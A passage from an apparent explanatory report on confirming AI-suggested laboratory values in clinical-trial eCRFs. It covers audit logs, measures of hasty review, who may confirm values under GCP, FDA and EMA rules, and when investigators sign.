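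Running the tool again won't reliably restore the missing suggestions, because the vendor may have replaced the model and a language model can produce different output from the same page. Saving only the accepted suggestions is also a mistake, because every saved suggestion would then match the value in the record and the tool would appear to make no errors.

Under the European guideline on computerised systems, metadata are part of the original record, and losing them may make data unusable. Its examples include the value of a field before and after a change. It would be a stretch to apply this to a rejected suggestion that never entered a field, and an inspector is unlikely to reject a correct haemoglobin value because the record of such a suggestion is missing. The loss is more serious if the missing log was the only record of who confirmed the values.

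### What a click proves

A click on "accept" proves that someone using M. Silva's account accepted 12.6 at a certain time, but not that M. Silva looked at the report. Adding a password or a formal electronic signature makes it more certain who clicked, but doesn't show what they did beforehand. The good clinical practice guideline defines a signature partly as an "expression of will", and people can willingly approve a number they haven't checked.

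The wording of the confirmation button can help a little. American rules require an electronic signature to include its meaning, and the button could do the same with a label such as "I compared this value with the report". A coordinator who clicks it without looking has made a false statement, which will make some people more careful. But after two hundred clicks, coordinators will probably stop noticing the label.

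Corrections are much better evidence than acceptances that the coordinator read the laboratory report. If the tool suggests 12.6 and the coordinator enters the 9.8 shown in the report, the coordinator almost certainly read the report, because the tool did not supply that number. An accepted 9.8 could have come from the report or from the screen. A good tool rarely needs correcting, so the record contains strong evidence of comparison for perhaps one value in a hundred.

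Independent entry provides the same strong evidence for nearly every value, as long as the software keeps the suggestion hidden. The saved first entry shows the coordinator had a number before seeing the tool's, although it doesn't show the number came from the right report. This evidence is probably the best argument for using independent entry on critical values, regardless of how many errors it prevents.

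Software can record actions that make a comparison with the report more likely, such as the coordinator opening the right page and clicking on the row. The coordinator could still open the page without reading it. But if the log shows that nobody opened the report, and the site has no paper copy, nobody compared the value with it.

### Signs of hasty review

Logs can help identify which coordinators or sites deserve a closer look. Three measures are easy to calculate: the share of suggestions a person accepts, the seconds they spend on each value, and the errors others find afterwards. The case for using these measures rests mainly on reasoning, and each can make a careful person look careless or the reverse.

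A very high acceptance rate is suspicious only if the tool makes mistakes. If a separate check finds that the tool gets about 1% of a laboratory's values wrong, a coordinator who has accepted all of 2,000 suggestions has probably let through about 20 errors. With fewer values, the acceptance rate is not very informative. Even a coordinator who caught every error would have about a 37% chance of accepting all of the first 100 suggestions, because none of them would be wrong. Because errors cluster, long runs without a correction are more common than this calculation implies.

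A low acceptance rate doesn't prove that a coordinator is checking carefully either. The site may receive bad scans, or the coordinator may be changing 1.40 to 1.4 or replacing correctly converted values with the numbers printed on the report. It makes sense to compare coordinators only on similar reports, and to look at what they changed as well as how often.

Time per value, which seems like a more direct measure, is informative in extreme cases. Someone who accepts 20 values in 10 seconds, without having opened the report before, can't have made the 84 comparisons described earlier. But the gap between clicks can greatly understate the time spent checking. A coordinator who follows the good advice to read the report first, spends two minutes on it, and then accepts 20 values in 20 seconds appears to spend one second on each, although the real figure is seven. A coordinator with a paper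 copy may never open the report on the screen. Long times are no better as evidence, because the software can't distinguish thinking about a value from answering the phone.

Time was only weakly linked to accuracy in Beck and colleagues' experiment, so it is useful for spotting impossible speeds but not for ranking people who all work at a plausible pace. The total time a report was open is a better measure than the gap between clicks.

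Errors that a monitor finds later are the most convincing sign of a weak review, because they show what it missed. However, the count depends on how much the monitor checks. If one site has 3 errors in 60 verified values and another has 6 in 600, the second has twice as many errors but a rate of 1% instead of 5%. With only 60 values checked, the first site's true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 14%. A site that nobody has verified will have no errors on record. The sponsor should therefore divide the number of errors by the number of values someone checked, not by the number the coordinator accepted.

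Some later corrections aren't the coordinator's fault. For example, changing the potassium from 6.1 to 4.2 after the laboratory issues a corrected report shows that the process worked. The reason recorded for the change distinguishes this case from a misread column, but only if people write more than "data entry error". Mistakes that both the coordinator and the monitor make, and reports that nobody uploaded, will never appear in the count.

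The three measures are more useful together. A site that accepts every suggestion, rarely opens reports and has several errors in a small verified sample probably has a real problem. A second person should then enter a sample of that site's values without seeing the suggestions. If this confirms the errors, the coordinators need retraining or the workflow needs to change. None of the measures should become a target, because if coordinators learn that ten seconds per value is acceptable, some will let the screen sit for ten seconds.

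### Who may confirm a value

The rules fit best when delegated site staff confirm the values. When the investigator delegates data entry, the good clinical practice guideline calls for a record of who has the task and for supervision proportionate to the data's importance. The FDA recommends that only the investigator or delegated study staff correct data in the eCRF. A site could list "confirming AI suggestions" as a separate task in its delegation record. No rule requires this, but it would prompt someone to train the coordinator on the errors the tool tends to make.

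It is harder to say whether the tool company's reviewers may confirm values, as they do for some of Castor's customers. The good clinical practice guideline doesn't rule it out. An investigator may delegate tasks to outside providers. The sponsor may help to find them and must give the investigator information about any it proposes, but the investigator makes the final decision on whether a provider is suitable. According to *Can Sponsors Contract Service Providers for Investigator Tasks?*, a summary of EMA's questions and answers, a contract between sponsor and provider should make clear that the investigator keeps adequate control and oversight of such tasks.

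In practice, this control could easily be weak. An investigator with a busy clinic may never have met the reviewers, and may have accepted them because the sponsor had already chosen the software. To oversee them properly, the investigator would need at least their names and qualifications, their correction rates, and a sample of confirmed values to check against the reports.

The FDA's recommendation about delegated staff applies to corrections of data already in the eCRF, so it doesn't strictly apply when the company's reviewer corrects a suggestion before entry. The simplest way to avoid relying on this rather technical distinction is for the investigator to formally delegate the task, whether corrections are made before or after entry.

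The company also has a conflict of interest, because it sells the tool and each correction its reviewers make adds to the tool's published error rate. There is no evidence that the reviewers are lenient, but a sponsor shouldn't rely on their corrections alone to measure accuracy. Someone independent should check a sample. The company's reviewers are probably most useful for preparing difficult scans, with a coordinator at the site making the final comparison for critical values. The coordinator would need to know exactly what the reviewers had checked.

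The sponsor is the least suitable party to confirm values. The guideline makes the investigator responsible for the data that the site reports and bars the sponsor from having exclusive control of them. If the sponsor's staff chose which haemoglobin value to enter, the sponsor would in effect be reporting data to itself. It also has the greatest interest in what the trial finds. The sponsor should not change the site's data without the investigator's agreement, though read literally this rule may not cover a first entry. The same objection may apply to a vendor working for the sponsor, since the European guideline on computerised systems applies its references to sponsors to their service providers too.

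The *FAQ* from BASG, the Austrian medicines regulator, makes an exception that lets a sponsor's representative fill in data management questionnaires about corrections to the forms. Someone must specify in writing beforehand who may do this and when, the record must show who entered what and when, and the investigator must approve the entry. The answer cites an older edition of good clinical practice and doesn't concern AI. It suggests that a sponsor could help with occasional corrections, but the conditions would make this a poor way to process thousands of laboratory values.

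The limit on sponsor changes also affects software updates. The European guideline bars the sponsor from making automatic changes as well as manual ones unless the investigator has authorised them. If a new version of the tool rereads old reports and finds different values, it should raise a query and show the coordinator the report instead of overwriting the old values, since the new version may be the one that is wrong.

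A sponsor that supplies the AI tool is responsible for it, while the investigator is responsible for the values. EMA's notice makes the sponsor ultimately responsible for showing that a system has been properly validated, even if the vendor did all the testing. If the sponsor can't show this, inspectors may recommend that regulators disregard the affected data when they assess the medicine. The sponsor therefore can't excuse a badly tested tool by saying that coordinators accepted its suggestions.

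### When the investigator signs

Section 6.3 of the European guideline on computerised systems leaves the sponsor to choose and justify when the investigator signs the data, taking into account the kind of data, the length of the trial and the decisions that depend on the data. The investigator should sign before any interim analysis and before the final analysis. Data on serious adverse events, on the trial's main outcomes and for safety committees also need timely signatures.

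A single signature just before the database closes can come too late to prevent harm and cover too many values to review carefully. If the haemoglobin of 12.6 had hidden a bleed in March, a signature in November would not help the participant, and a safety committee that met in June would have seen the wrong value. With 450 blood chemistry results for each of 20 participants, the investigator would be endorsing 9,000 values at once, and looking at each for just one second would take two and a half hours. The guideline also discourages signing batches of workbooks because this defeats the purpose of a thorough review. The same reasoning counts against a button that accepts a whole page of suggestions, although the guideline doesn't mention one.

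The FDA's 2013 guidance is less strict about timing. The investigator should review and sign each participant's completed eCRF before the data are archived or submitted to the agency. One late signature could meet that recommendation, so a sponsor running a trial in both regions should plan around the European text. If the eCRF changes after the investigator signs it, the FDA recommends that the investigator review the changes and sign again. A late correction to an AI-suggested value would therefore need a new signature.

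The confirmation record can make the investigator's sign-off more meaningful, though sign-off can't replace confirmation. Before signing, the investigator could see how many values staff had accepted, corrected or left unreviewed, and a list of corrections to critical results. An investigator who knows the participant might notice that a haemoglobin of 12.6 doesn't fit someone who looked pale and tired at the visit, which comparing the recorded value with its source wouldn't reveal.
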